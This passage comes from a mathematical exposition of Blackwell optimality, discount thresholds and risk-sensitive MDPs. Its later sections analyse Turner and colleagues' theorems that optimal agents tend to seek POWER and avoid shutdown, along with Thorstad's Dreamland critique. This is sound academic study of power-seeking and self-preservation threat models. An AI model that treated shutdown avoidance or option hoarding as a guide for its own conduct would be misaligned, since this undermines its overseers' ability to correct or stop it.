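The core of the proof compares two streams with equal gains. Let D be the sequence of leads of the first stream over the second, which is bounded because the gains are equal. The first stream minus the second is D minus a copy of D delayed by one step, with a 0 in front. By translation invariance, the first stream is therefore at least as good as the second exactly if D is at least as good as the delayed copy. By the compensation principle, D is as good as the delayed copy with D's average in place of the 0. By monotonicity, having the average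 in front is at least as good as having 0 there exactly if the average is not negative. In the tied fork, the lead of Left over Right is 0, then 0.4 forever, so its average is 0.4 and Left is better. If the gains differ, the axioms imply that the stream with the higher gain is better.

This argument relies mainly on the compensation principle, which some readers may doubt. Jonsson gives a different argument that replaces the principle with weaker conditions. One is anonymity, which requires indifference when two steps swap their rewards. Another is that giving both streams the same extra first reward doesn't change their ranking. If a preference satisfies these conditions, the first two axioms and a consistency requirement for long finite horizons, then any policy it ranks best among the stationary ones is optimal in gain and bias. The preference doesn't have to compare every pair of streams.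 This matters because nobody can write down an explicit rule that satisfies monotonicity and anonymity and compares all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

Jonsson's axioms rank policies only by the first two criteria, gain and bias. Anonymity makes the two corridors equally good, since they contain the same rewards in a different order, and the compensation principle makes u and w equally good when c = 1. Blackwell optimality breaks both ties in favour of the earlier reward (u is ahead of w by (1−γ)/(1+γ) in discounted value). A Blackwell-optimal policy is always optimal in gain and bias, so an agent that accepts the axioms can follow one and do no worse than with any other stationary policy. But the axioms give it no reason to prefer that policy to others that tie with it in gain and bias, because the higher-order criteria come from impatience, however slight, and an agent that doesn't discount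 isn't impatient.

### Agents that are not risk-neutral

Jonsson's framework averages over chance before it compares streams, so an agent that follows it must prefer an even chance of 1 or 4 to a certain 2. All the agents above are risk-neutral in this way. A common model of other attitudes to risk replaces the average of the total discounted reward Z by

(1/θ)·ln E[exp(θZ)],

where E is the average over chance and θ expresses the attitude to risk. For θ near 0 this is roughly the mean of Z plus θ/2 times its variance, so an agent with negative θ is risk-averse. If nothing in the environment is random, as in the fork, the formula reduces to Z and θ makes no difference.

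When outcomes are random, the agent may need a rule that changes over time. Suppose it chooses in every round between a certain reward of 1 and a fair coin toss for 0 or 3. A risk-neutral agent always tosses. An agent with θ = −1 values the first toss at about 0.64, so it takes the certain reward. But discounting shrinks the stakes in later rounds, so the agent is less averse to the gamble. In the k-th round after the first, it chooses as if its risk parameter were θγᵏ, and it starts to toss once this rises above about −0.48. At γ = 0.9, it takes the certain reward for 7 rounds and tosses from then on. At γ = 0.99, it waits 73 rounds. The waiting time grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is optimal at every sufficiently high discount rate.

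*Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control* (2024) gives two reasons why Blackwell's proof fails here. Values are no longer ratios of polynomials in the discount rate, and every optimal policy may be one that changes over time. Infinitely many policies change over time, so the proof can no longer use a finite list of ties.

*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) proves that in a finite MDP, for any fixed θ and γ, some optimal policy settles on one rule after a finite number of steps, as the agent with the coin does. For any given γ, if θ is close enough to 0, some optimal policy uses one rule from the start, and that rule is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent.

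Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, discuss a weaker counterpart of Blackwell's theorem about the agent's early steps, which they and Bäuerle had proved in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control*. For any given step, such as the tenth, once the discount rate is close enough to 1, an agent that used the optimal policy's rule for that step at every step would maximise the risk-sensitive version of long-run average reward. In the coin example, that rule is to take the certain reward, even though at every discount rate below 1 the agent ends up tossing forever. The rule that the agent finally settles on is therefore not a guide to what it does as γ approaches 1. For simplicity, Pitera and Stettner assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. They note that weaker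 mixing conditions are enough, but a random version of the fork would still fall outside the theorem, because an agent that has reached one terminal state can never get to another.

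## How patient must the agent be?

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but it doesn't specify how close. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount rate above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In the fork with R(h) = 0.2, R(x) = 0.6, R(y) = 0.9 and R(z) = 0.3, the threshold is 4/7, so an agent with an effective horizon of three steps is patient enough. In some environments with only ten states, a horizon of a million steps is far too short.

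If we know the threshold, or an upper bound on it, we can compute Blackwell-optimal policies simply by solving an ordinary discounted problem at any discount rate above that value.

### The rate for one policy and the rate for all

Each Blackwell-optimal policy has a rate of its own, from which it stays optimal all the way up to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this rate can be lower than the threshold. In their example, the agent chooses one of three actions at the start and has no choices afterwards. (Here the rewards belong to moves, not states.) The first action pays 1 at once and nothing later. The second pays 0, then 6, then −8. The third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their values are

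1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The second value equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2 and is higher in between. The third reaches its maximum of 1 at γ = 3/4. The first action is therefore optimal up to 1/4, worse than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and optimal again from 1/2 onwards, so its own rate is 1/2. But the threshold is 3/4, because the third action ties with the first there and is discount-optimal without being Blackwell-optimal.

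Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier papers often confused the two rates. Someone who solved this problem at γ = 0.75, which is above 1/2, could still get the third action as the answer. This is unlikely, though, because the first action is always optimal above its own rate. Another action can be optimal there only where it ties with the first, and policies with different values tie at only finitely many rates.

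A policy that is optimal at every discount factor γ we try may not be optimal at higher ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate as the only optimal policy as many times as we like, switching at whatever values of γ we choose. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other leads through a chain of states with a reward at each step. The second action's value is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are those rewards, so we can choose rewards that make it cross 1 wherever we want. With rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60, for example, the optimal action switches at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. We could instead put the switches at 0.99, 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999, and then the same action would be optimal at every γ below 0.99.

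### Near-ties push the threshold towards 1

The threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the number of states is fixed. Suppose R(y) in the fork is lowered from 0.9 to 0.601. Right now yields only 0.001 more per step than Left in the long run, and the agent still gives up 0.4 during its step at the hub. The two actions tie at γ = 0.4/0.401, or about 0.9975, which is a horizon of 401 steps. If R(y) is 0.600001, the horizon has to be about 400,000 steps for the tiny gain per step to make up for the 0.4 lost at the hub. If R(y) is exactly 0.6, both actions yield the same reward per step in the long run, but this does not push the threshold toward 1, because Left is better at every discount rate above 0.

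Any general bound therefore has to assume a limit on how finely the rewards and probabilities can differ. The usual assumption is that all rewards are integers between −W and W and all transition probabilities are fractions with the same denominator M. Decimal rewards fit this assumption once we multiply them by a positive constant, which doesn't change the optimal policies. The rewards of our original fork become 0, 2, 6, 9 and 3, so W = 9, and M = 1 because no transition is random.

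### Bounding the threshold with polynomials

At the threshold, two policies have equal value. Values are ratios of polynomials in γ, so the threshold is a root of a polynomial, and under the assumption above we can give that polynomial integer coefficients of limited size. Root separation bounds give a minimum distance between any two different roots of such a polynomial.

*The Complexity of Solving Stochastic Games on Graphs* (Andersson and Miltersen, 2009) used this idea to bound the threshold for a class of two-player games that includes MDPs. Grand-Clément and Petrik applied it to MDPs in 2023, with no assumption about how the states connect. They showed that the polynomial for the difference between two policies' values has a root at γ = 1 as well as at every tie, so the minimum distance between roots is also a minimum distance between the threshold and 1. Their bound is extremely loose.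 With 10 states, M = 10 and W = 1, it only rules out thresholds within about 10⁻⁵³⁴ of 1.

In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (October 2026) improved greatly on this with two changes. First, they compared only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because changing the action in one state can improve any policy that is not optimal. With n states, the polynomials then have degree at most n−1, instead of Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2n−1. Second, they wrote the polynomials in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, so the task is to bound the roots away from 0.

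A bound that Cauchy published in 1837 does this. If the largest coefficient of an integer polynomial has absolute value H, then every positive root is at least 1/(2H). To see why, divide the polynomial by ρ until its constant term is not zero. The constant term is an integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. If ρ is positive but below 1/(2H), all the other terms together are smaller than

Hρ + Hρ² + Hρ³ + … = Hρ/(1−ρ) < 1,

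so they can't cancel the constant term.

In the fork with integer rewards, Left and Right tie when 2(1−γ) + 9γ = 6, or 3 − 4ρ = 0 in terms of ρ. Here H = 4, so Cauchy's bound gives ρ ≥ 1/8, and the threshold for γ is at most 8/9. The actual root is ρ = 3/4, or γ = 4/7.

Usually we don't want to list all the polynomials, so we need a limit on H that covers every environment of a given size. Allamigeon and colleagues derive one by counting weighted forests in the graph of possible transitions, and conclude that the threshold satisfies

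1/ρ ≤ 4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · B,

where B is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 objects (rounded down if n+1 is odd). The left-hand side is the effective horizon minus one step. For the fork, the bound is 4 · 9 · 20 = 720, although the true value is 4/3. For 10 states, M = 10 and W = 1, it is about 1.8 × 10¹². By comparison, a formula that they quote from earlier work by Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz gives about 9 × 10²⁸.

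### An environment that demands a billion steps

The proof's horizon of a trillion steps for ten states is not much longer than the worst case requires. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an environment that we can picture as a staircase with n states. They use costs, which we turn into rewards. At the bottom, the agent can rest, for a reward of 0, or try to climb, for a reward of −(2W−1). A climb succeeds with probability 1/M, and otherwise the agent stays at the bottom. On each later stair, the agent has no choice. It moves up with probability 1/M and falls back to the bottom otherwise, with a reward of 0 either way. The top is a terminal state with a reward of 1 per step.

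An attempt reaches the top only if n−1 moves in a row succeed, which has probability 1/Mⁿ⁻¹. The agent then collects 1 per step from step n−1 onwards, which is worth γⁿ⁻¹/(1−γ) at the start. Trying is therefore better than resting exactly when

γⁿ⁻¹/(1−γ) > (2W−1) · Mⁿ⁻¹.

A failed attempt returns the agent to the bottom, where it faces the same choice again, so if one attempt is worth making, the agent should keep trying. If W is above 1, adding W−1 to every reward brings all rewards between −W and W without changing the ranking of policies.

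With n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, the agent climbs only if 1−γ is about one in a billion or less. An agent with γ = 0.999999 has a horizon of a million steps, but the climb takes a billion attempts on average. That agent therefore rests at the bottom forever, even though a climber eventually reaches the top and then earns 1 at every step.

The staircase matches the upper bound in its dependence on M, since both contain the factor Mⁿ⁻¹. For these values the two still differ by a factor of about 1,850, mostly because of B, which grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ. Allamigeon and colleagues leave this gap as an open problem. They show that their limits on the degree and coefficients of the polynomials are essentially the best possible, so a better upper bound would need to use more than these limits.

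### Deterministic environments

The staircase is hard only because its transitions are random. If M = 1, every climb succeeds and the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ disappears. A deterministic environment can still have a high threshold if its rewards nearly cancel. Suppose the agent can stay where it is and get 0, or go round a loop of two states that gives rewards of −99 and then 100. The loop is worth taking only if 100γ > 99, so the threshold is 0.99. With longer loops, the rewards become the coefficients of a longer polynomial, and how high the threshold can be depends on how close to 1 a root of that polynomial can be.

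For fixed W, Allamigeon and colleagues find loops whose required horizon grows at least as fast as exp(c·(n log n)^(1/3)), and they prove that no deterministic environment requires a horizon longer than exp(c′·√n·log n), where c and c′ are constants. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n but more slowly than the staircase's exponential horizon. Finding the true rate probably depends on an open question about integer polynomials that they expect to be hard to answer.

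The agent needs much less patience if we only want its policy to be average-optimal, meaning that it has the highest long-run average reward. In deterministic environments, every discount-optimal policy is average-optimal once 1/ρ exceeds 4W times the number of ways to choose three of n+1 objects, which is 660 for n = 10 and W = 1. On the staircase, however, this weaker standard doesn't help, because an agent that rests gets an average reward of 0 when it could get 1.

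### How often is the threshold high?

The staircase and the near-tied fork are special cases, so we now consider random rewards. We again draw the rewards in the fork independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and write b for the larger of R(y) and R(z). The score of Right is (1−γ)R(h) + γb, which moves in a straight line from R(h) to b as γ rises from 0 to 1. The agent's first move therefore changes above a given γ exactly when R(x) lies between the score at that γ and b.

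These two numbers are (1−γ)·|R(h) − b| apart. Because R(x) is uniform and independent of the other rewards, the probability that it falls between them is their average distance:

P(threshold > γ) = (1−γ) · E|R(h) − b|,

where E is the average over reward functions. The larger of R(h) and b is the largest of three uniform draws, so its average is 3/4. R(h) and b have averages of 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to 7/6, so the smaller of the two has an average of 7/6 − 3/4 = 5/12. The average difference is 3/4 − 5/12 = 1/3, and therefore

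P(threshold > γ) = (1−γ)/3.

The choice at the hub does not raise the threshold, because the agent prefers the better of y and z at every γ above 0. The threshold exceeds the agent's discount rate for about 3.3% of reward functions at γ = 0.9 and about 0.33% at γ = 0.99. Adding terminal states behind the hub increases this share only slightly, to at most (1−γ)/2.

For the onlooker with a uniform prior, the limit γ → 1 therefore approximates a moderately patient agent well. If the agent's discount rate is 0.9 and she uses the limiting probability of 2/3 that Right is optimal, her error is (1−γ)/6, or about 0.017. This is half of (1−γ)/3 because switches in opposite directions partly cancel.

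The agent needs almost no patience for a typical reward function, but a few near-ties require very long horizons. The probability that it needs a horizon of more than H steps is 1/(3H), which falls so slowly that the average required horizon is infinite.

### Worst-case rewards with a little noise

Smoothed analysis measures how long an algorithm takes to solve an environment after an adversary chooses the environment and its rewards and a little independent random noise is added to each reward. The two smoothed analyses relevant to the threshold cover two-player games with deterministic transitions, in which each state belongs to one of two players with opposite aims. A deterministic MDP is the special case in which one player makes all the choices.

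Loff and Skomra (2024), in *Smoothed Analysis of Deterministic Discounted and Mean-Payoff Games*, study a form of policy iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and switches to better actions. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/φ to rewards between −1 and 1. With high probability, their algorithm then solves an n-state game in time polynomial in n and φ, for both discounted and long-run average reward. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) write in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* that this result covers only ergodic games, in which every starting state has the same long-run average reward under optimal play. That would exclude the fork, where an agent starting at x can't reach the rewards of y or z.

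In October 2026, Asadi and colleagues proved a result for all deterministic game graphs and any independent noise whose density is at most φ and whose tails shrink exponentially, such as Gaussian or uniform noise. They also proved that the expected running time is polynomial. This is stronger than a high-probability bound, which would still allow rare, exponentially slow cases to dominate the average.

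Both theorems are about running time, but the threshold is central to the proof by Asadi and colleagues. Known bounds on the number of rounds in policy iteration grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so the algorithm is fast if the threshold is not too close to 1. As in the fork, a threshold very close to 1 requires a near-tie, and noise makes near-ties unlikely. Consider a move between two states with the same long-run average reward, and compare making this move with playing optimally from the start. With all other rewards fixed, the difference in value approaches a constant plus the move's own reward as γ → 1. This limit can be non-zero but smaller than δ in size only if that reward falls in an interval of length 2δ, which has probability at most 2δφ. Asadi and colleagues prove a similar bound on the probability of near-ties between the long-run averages of two states. They also show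 that, when these averages are equal, the advantage of one move over another changes slowly with γ above the threshold.

To bound the expected running time, they have to deal with the heavy tail we saw in the fork. They cap the threshold value of 1/(1−γ) at the number of strategies and prove that the expected capped value is polynomial. They can do this because their algorithm has a fallback that limits the number of rounds even in the worst case.

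Asadi and colleagues define the threshold as the rate above which Blackwell-optimal strategies stay optimal, so in the three-action example it would be 1/2 instead of 3/4. The difference causes no problem here because they prove that, with probability 1, noisy rewards produce no ties at any discount rate on a list fixed in advance. Their algorithm uses the list γ = 1 − e⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

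Neither result applies to random transitions, where noise in the rewards may not help, as the staircase shows. For n = 10, M = 10 and W = 1, changing every reward by up to 0.1 changes the required 1−γ by less than a factor of two, because the difficulty comes from the small chance of reaching the top. Loff and Skomra also cite a 2023 result by Christ and Yannakakis, who found MDPs with random transitions on which the number of rounds of standard policy iteration grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with noise in the rewards. Other algorithms can solve the same problems quickly.

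### Computing a Blackwell-optimal policy

If we know the transitions and rewards, the simplest method is to choose a discount rate above the upper bound on the threshold and solve the discounted problem. Value iteration is far too slow at such rates. At the October 2026 bound for 10 states, M = 10 and W = 1, cutting the error to a thousandth would take about 13 trillion sweeps. Linear programming is much better suited, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, not on the effective horizon. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any MDP with rational data, even with their much looser bound.

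Veinott's method compares gain, then bias, then the higher orders, and doesn't need a discount rate. Allamigeon and colleagues show that in deterministic environments the number of orders we have to check grows at most in proportion to √(n(1 + log W)). For large n and moderate W, this is far fewer than the n + 1 orders of the general case.

We can also keep γ as a symbol in the calculation. To improve a policy, we only need to know which of two values is larger when γ is close to 1. We can tell from the sign of the first non-zero coefficient when their difference is expanded in powers of ρ. In the fork with integer rewards, Right beats Left when 3 − 4ρ is positive. The constant term is positive, so Right wins when ρ is small. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) use this approach in *Efficient computation of Blackwell optimal policies using rational functions*. An older symbolic method, which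 goes back to the 1960s, applies the simplex algorithm for linear programs to power series. It divides the range of discount rates into intervals on which one policy stays optimal. It always finishes, but Grand-Clément and Petrik know of no guarantee on how long it takes. For the fork, it would return Left for γ below 4/7 and Right above.

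## Why do most reward functions favour keeping options open?

Because the onlooker's predictions depend on her prior, Turner and colleagues look for a statement that holds for every prior. They compare each reward function with all the others made by rearranging its values among the states. When the environment has the right symmetry, at least half of these rearrangements favour the action that keeps more options open, whichever reward function we start from. They also define POWER, a measure of how much control a state gives the agent.

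### POWER

POWER is the optimal value that the agent can get from a state, averaged over reward functions and put on a per-step scale:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the optimal value from s, and E is the average over the prior D, under which rewards must stay within fixed limits. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being at s, which the agent can't influence. The discount weights on the remaining rewards sum to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives a reward per step.

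In the fork, an agent at x stays there forever, so V*(x) − R(x) is γ/(1−γ) times R(x), and the POWER of x is the average of R(x). An agent at the hub h moves to the better of y and z and stays there, so the POWER of h is the average of max(R(y), R(z)). If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, x has a POWER of 1/2 and h has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. The start state has a higher POWER, 2/3 + γ²/12, because the agent can still reach all three terminal states.

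One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Under uniform rewards, Right therefore seeks more POWER than Left.

POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in a good state. Suppose that from state a it can stay put or move to b, but must return from b immediately. Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) for a state like a, which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. This is higher than a terminal state's POWER of 1/2, but lower than the 2/3 that a would have if the agent could also stay at b.

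Moves that a patient agent can quickly undo hardly change its POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ. Large changes come from moves that the agent can't quickly reverse, such as entering x.

Empowerment, an older measure, is how much the agent's actions can influence the state n steps later. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n, and that in some environments the result alternates between higher and lower values depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses the discount rate instead of n.

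But POWER also depends on the prior. If the prior puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 at x and 0 elsewhere, x has a POWER of 1 and the hub has a POWER of 0.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get by rearranging its values among the states. If the reward is 1 at one state of the fork and 0 at the other four, the orbit has five members. If all five values are different, it has 120. A prior over reward functions also has an orbit, which is the set of priors we can get by relabelling the states. If the states' rewards are independent and share the same distribution, relabelling doesn't change the prior, so its orbit has one member.

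Turner and colleagues say that one action is optimal over another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. An even split meets this definition, so it is weaker than "most" suggests. Their theorems therefore include an extra condition under which the reverse claim is false, meaning that in at least one orbit more members strictly favour the first action than the second.

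The definition also applies to priors, using optimality probabilities instead of a yes or no. A prior can put all its probability on one reward function, so results about priors also apply to individual reward functions.

### Swapping states

The original fork is a difficult case, so we begin with a more symmetrical one. Suppose the way to x also passes through a lobby, g, so that Left leads to g and then x, and Right leads to h and then y or z. Each terminal state is now two steps away.

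If we swap g with h and x with y, the visit distribution of Left becomes that of "Right, then y". In Turner and colleagues' terms, Right's visit distributions contain a copy of Left's. Right also allows "Right, then z", which has no counterpart under Left.

If γ = 0.5 and the rewards are R(g) = 0.2, R(x) = 1, R(h) = 0, R(y) = 0.9 and R(z) = 0, then on the scale we used for the fork, Left scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 and Right scores 0.45. The swap changes the rewards to R(g) = 0, R(x) = 0.9, R(h) = 0.2 and R(y) = 1, so Left scores 0.45 and Right scores 0.6.

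The general proof is short. For a reward vector r, write L(r) for the best value that Left can achieve and M(r) for the best value that Right can achieve. Let σ be the swap and σr the rewards after it. Relabelling the states in both a visit distribution and a reward vector leaves their dot product unchanged. Right has a copy of everything that Left can do, so

M(σr) ≥ L(r).

This holds for every reward vector, including σr. Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so we also have

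M(r) ≥ L(σr).

Now suppose that r strictly favours Left, which means L(r) > M(r). Putting the three inequalities together gives

M(σr) ≥ L(r) > M(r) ≥ L(σr),

so σr strictly favours Right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap. Every member of the orbit that favours Left thus has its own partner that favours Right, and Right can't be in the minority. (This is also why σ may only exchange states in pairs. The second inequality needs a relabelling that undoes itself.)

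Turner and colleagues state this result for any finite MDP, including those with random transitions, in Proposition 6.9. If the visit distributions of action a contain a copy of those of action a′, then most reward functions favour a over a′ as the optimal action, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If the agent has other actions to choose from, they must not lead to the states behind a and a′, because otherwise the swap could also change the value of a third action. If a also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, such as "Right, then z" here, some orbit has a strict majority for a at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

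By the same proposition, a seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most elements of every orbit, provided that the agent can't return to its starting state after a′. Turner and colleagues suggest applying this to a robot that crosses a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase at once removes options, so optimal policies should tend not to do it.

### A delay breaks the symmetry

In the original fork, Left takes the agent straight to a terminal state, where it stays, while Right always takes it to the hub for one step first. No relabelling turns one pattern into the other, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply.

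We can see what this does to the count by assigning the values 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0 to the five states in some order. There are 60 distinct arrangements because two of the values are equal. We can check each arrangement, since right is optimal when (1−γ)R(h) + γ·max(R(y), R(z)) is at least R(x).

At γ = 0.5, Right is optimal only if the average of the hub's reward and the better terminal reward is at least R(x). This is impossible if x has 1 or 0.9, so Left is optimal in all 24 of those arrangements. If x has 0.6, Right is optimal only when the hub has either 1 or 0.9 and y or z has the other, so Left is optimal in 8 of the 12 arrangements. If x has 0, Right is optimal in all 24. In total, Left is optimal in 32 arrangements and Right in 28.

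| Discount rate | Right optimal | Left optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 33 | 27 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 32 | 28 |
| 0.25 to 0.33 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.33 to 0.4 | 29 | 31 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 28 | 32 |
| 0.6 to 0.67 | 32 | 28 |
| 0.67 to 0.75 | 34 | 26 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 40 | 20 |

At the boundaries, some arrangements are tied. Swapping x with y may no longer make Right the better choice. Suppose x has reward 0.9, y has 0.6, and the hub and z have 0. At γ = 0.5, Left scores 0.9 and Right scores 0.3. After the swap, Left still wins by 0.6 to 0.45, because half of Right's weight falls on the hub, which has no reward.

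POWER avoids this problem because the hub's POWER leaves out the hub's own reward, the term that spoils the comparison between the actions. Under any prior, the POWER of x is the average of R(x), and the POWER of h is the average of max(R(y), R(z)), so the swap of x and y works. The hub therefore has at least as much POWER as x for most priors in every orbit, at every discount rate. At γ = 0.5, Right seeks more POWER than Left for most rearrangements of a prior, even though Left is optimal in 32 of our 60 arrangements.

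Thorstad describes the example that Turner and colleagues use throughout their paper. From the start, the agent can shut down, which is a terminal state, or enter one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance, where the agent can't stay, and two inner states connected to each other. In the right room it can stay at either inner state, and in the left room at only one. Thorstad concludes that shutdown loses to both rooms at every discount rate, but this overlooks the rooms' delay, which is the same as the hub's.

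A simple orbit is a counterexample to this conclusion for the left room. In this orbit, one of the eight states has reward 0 and the other seven have reward 1. Shutdown is optimal in seven of the eight arrangements, all except the one with the 0 at the shutdown state. Going left is optimal in only six, because it is not optimal when the 0 is at the room's entrance or at the one inner state where the agent can stay. These counts hold at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues limit their claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown to average reward.

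### Average reward needs less symmetry

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward ignores the step at the hub and compares only long-run outcomes, meaning the shares of time it spends in each state. In the fork, it can spend all its time at x, all at y or all at z. Swapping x with y turns the outcome at x into the outcome at y, so Right now has a copy of Left's only long-run outcome, as well as the outcome at z.

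Theorem 6.13 gives the general result for two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. If neither set shares any states with the remaining non-dominated outcomes, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an average-optimal outcome. If the larger set also has a non-dominated outcome outside that copy, a strict majority of the reward functions in some orbit favour the larger set.

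Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If the agent can also reach another such state, then for most reward functions it is average-optimal to end up somewhere other than the first state. With a third such state, the majority is strict in some orbit. The result requires no further symmetry, because we can always swap the first state with the second.

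In the fork, Right is average-optimal in at least two thirds of every orbit. If we hold the rewards of the start and the hub fixed, there are six ways to distribute three different values among x, y and z. The highest value is at x in two of them, so Right is average-optimal in the other four. If some of the values are equal, Right's share is at least as large, because a policy that ties for the best average reward is still average-optimal. The share is exactly two thirds in our orbit of 60, where Right is average-optimal in 40 arrangements.

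Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that more symmetries give larger majorities, which Turner and colleagues had left open. In the example with the two rooms, avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, because only one of the four states where the agent can stay is the shutdown state. By the same argument, with k terminal states behind the hub, Right is average-optimal for at least k/(k+1) of every orbit. The majority grows quickly in a rich environment, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

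### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Designers often model an agent's shutdown as a terminal state. Average-optimal agents tend not to end up in such a state if they could stay somewhere else instead (Corollary 6.14). Since an agent can't leave a terminal state, it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

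The corollary implies less about states that the agent can leave. A robot can idle in the centre of a room, so the centre is also a state where it can stay forever. Under most reward functions, it is average-optimal for the robot to spend the long run elsewhere, but it may still cross the centre or stop there for a while.

In the Pac-Man example, the rules of the video game stay the same, but any reward function over screens can replace the score. Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes left, he dies, and the game freezes on a final screen showing its state when he died. If he goes in another direction, he can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Not going left is therefore average-optimal for most reward functions, even though almost none of them resemble the real score.

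Many of those other outcomes are also deaths. Each final screen is a separate terminal state, so a reward function may well favour one where Pac-Man dies later in another corner. The corollary implies that he has a reason to avoid this death now, but not that he tends to survive for good.

Thorstad uses an example he calls Dreamland to show that the same argument can lead to the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything that the agent could do in either room, and this time the copy has no extra delay, so most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the fork, replacing x with a network of 98 states where the agent can stay would make Left average-optimal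 in at least 98% of every orbit.

Thorstad sees a dilemma. If we can predict agents' behaviour from the theorem, we can protect ourselves by building a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, it would treat Dreamland much like a single shutdown state, and we can't infer much from shutdown being modelled as one state. The second option seems more plausible for sheep, but it means that the modeller has to justify assuming that the agent could value the states very differently, both for the rooms and for Dreamland.

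### From average reward to a patient agent

The theorems about average optimality describe the limit as γ approaches 1, so they don't directly cover an agent with γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ up to and including γ = 1. Therefore, if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another in the limit, it also does so at all discount rates close enough to 1. They leave open whether the corresponding result holds for optimality probability.

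For a single orbit, most of this step follows from Blackwell's theorem. With n states, an orbit has at most n! members. Each member has a Blackwell threshold below 1, and since there are finitely many members, the highest threshold is also below 1. At any discount rate above the highest threshold, every discount-optimal policy is also average-optimal for its member of the orbit. If only one of the two actions is average-optimal for a given member, the discounted agent must take it too. Without ties in average reward, the count is therefore the same at all these discount rates.

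The highest threshold in our orbit of 60 is 0.9. It occurs when the reward is 0.9 at x, 0 at the hub and 1 at y or z, because the agent must accept one step without reward to gain 0.1 more per step afterwards. At discount rates between 0.9 and 1, Right is optimal in 40 of the 60 arrangements. In orbits where rewards are nearly equal, the threshold is much closer to 1, so no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for every orbit.

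Ties can reverse the result. Suppose the path to the right leads through two lobbies before the agent can choose between y and z. Giving one of the six states reward 0 and the others reward 1 produces an orbit of six reward functions. Right is average-optimal for all six, since y and z can't both have reward 0. Left is average-optimal for five, so Right is average-optimal for more of them, as the theorem implies.

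For a discounted agent, Left is still optimal in five. Right is optimal in only four, because it loses if the 0 is in either lobby. The average-reward agent was indifferent in those two cases, and a discounted agent isn't, however patient it is. For this orbit, the majority for Right therefore disappears at every discount rate between 0 and 1. (In the original fork, with its single lobby, this can't happen. If we go through the possible patterns of equal rewards, Right is never in the minority once γ is close enough to 1.)

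If the onlooker's prior has a density and the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, such ties have probability zero, and each action's optimality probability tends to its average-optimality probability as γ approaches 1. Any prior in the orbit that gives Right a strictly higher probability in the limit then also gives it a higher probability at all discount rates close enough to 1. Only under priors that make the two probabilities equal in the limit can either action be the more likely one to be optimal at discount rates near 1.

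This makes the claim about shutdown more useful, since it extends to very patient discounted agents whenever there are no ties. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The symmetry argument doesn't establish this, because the theorems compare sets of states and don't cover whether others lose when the agent keeps its options open. Thorstad also points out that POWER in this technical sense is just as useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales.

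### When seeking POWER is a detour

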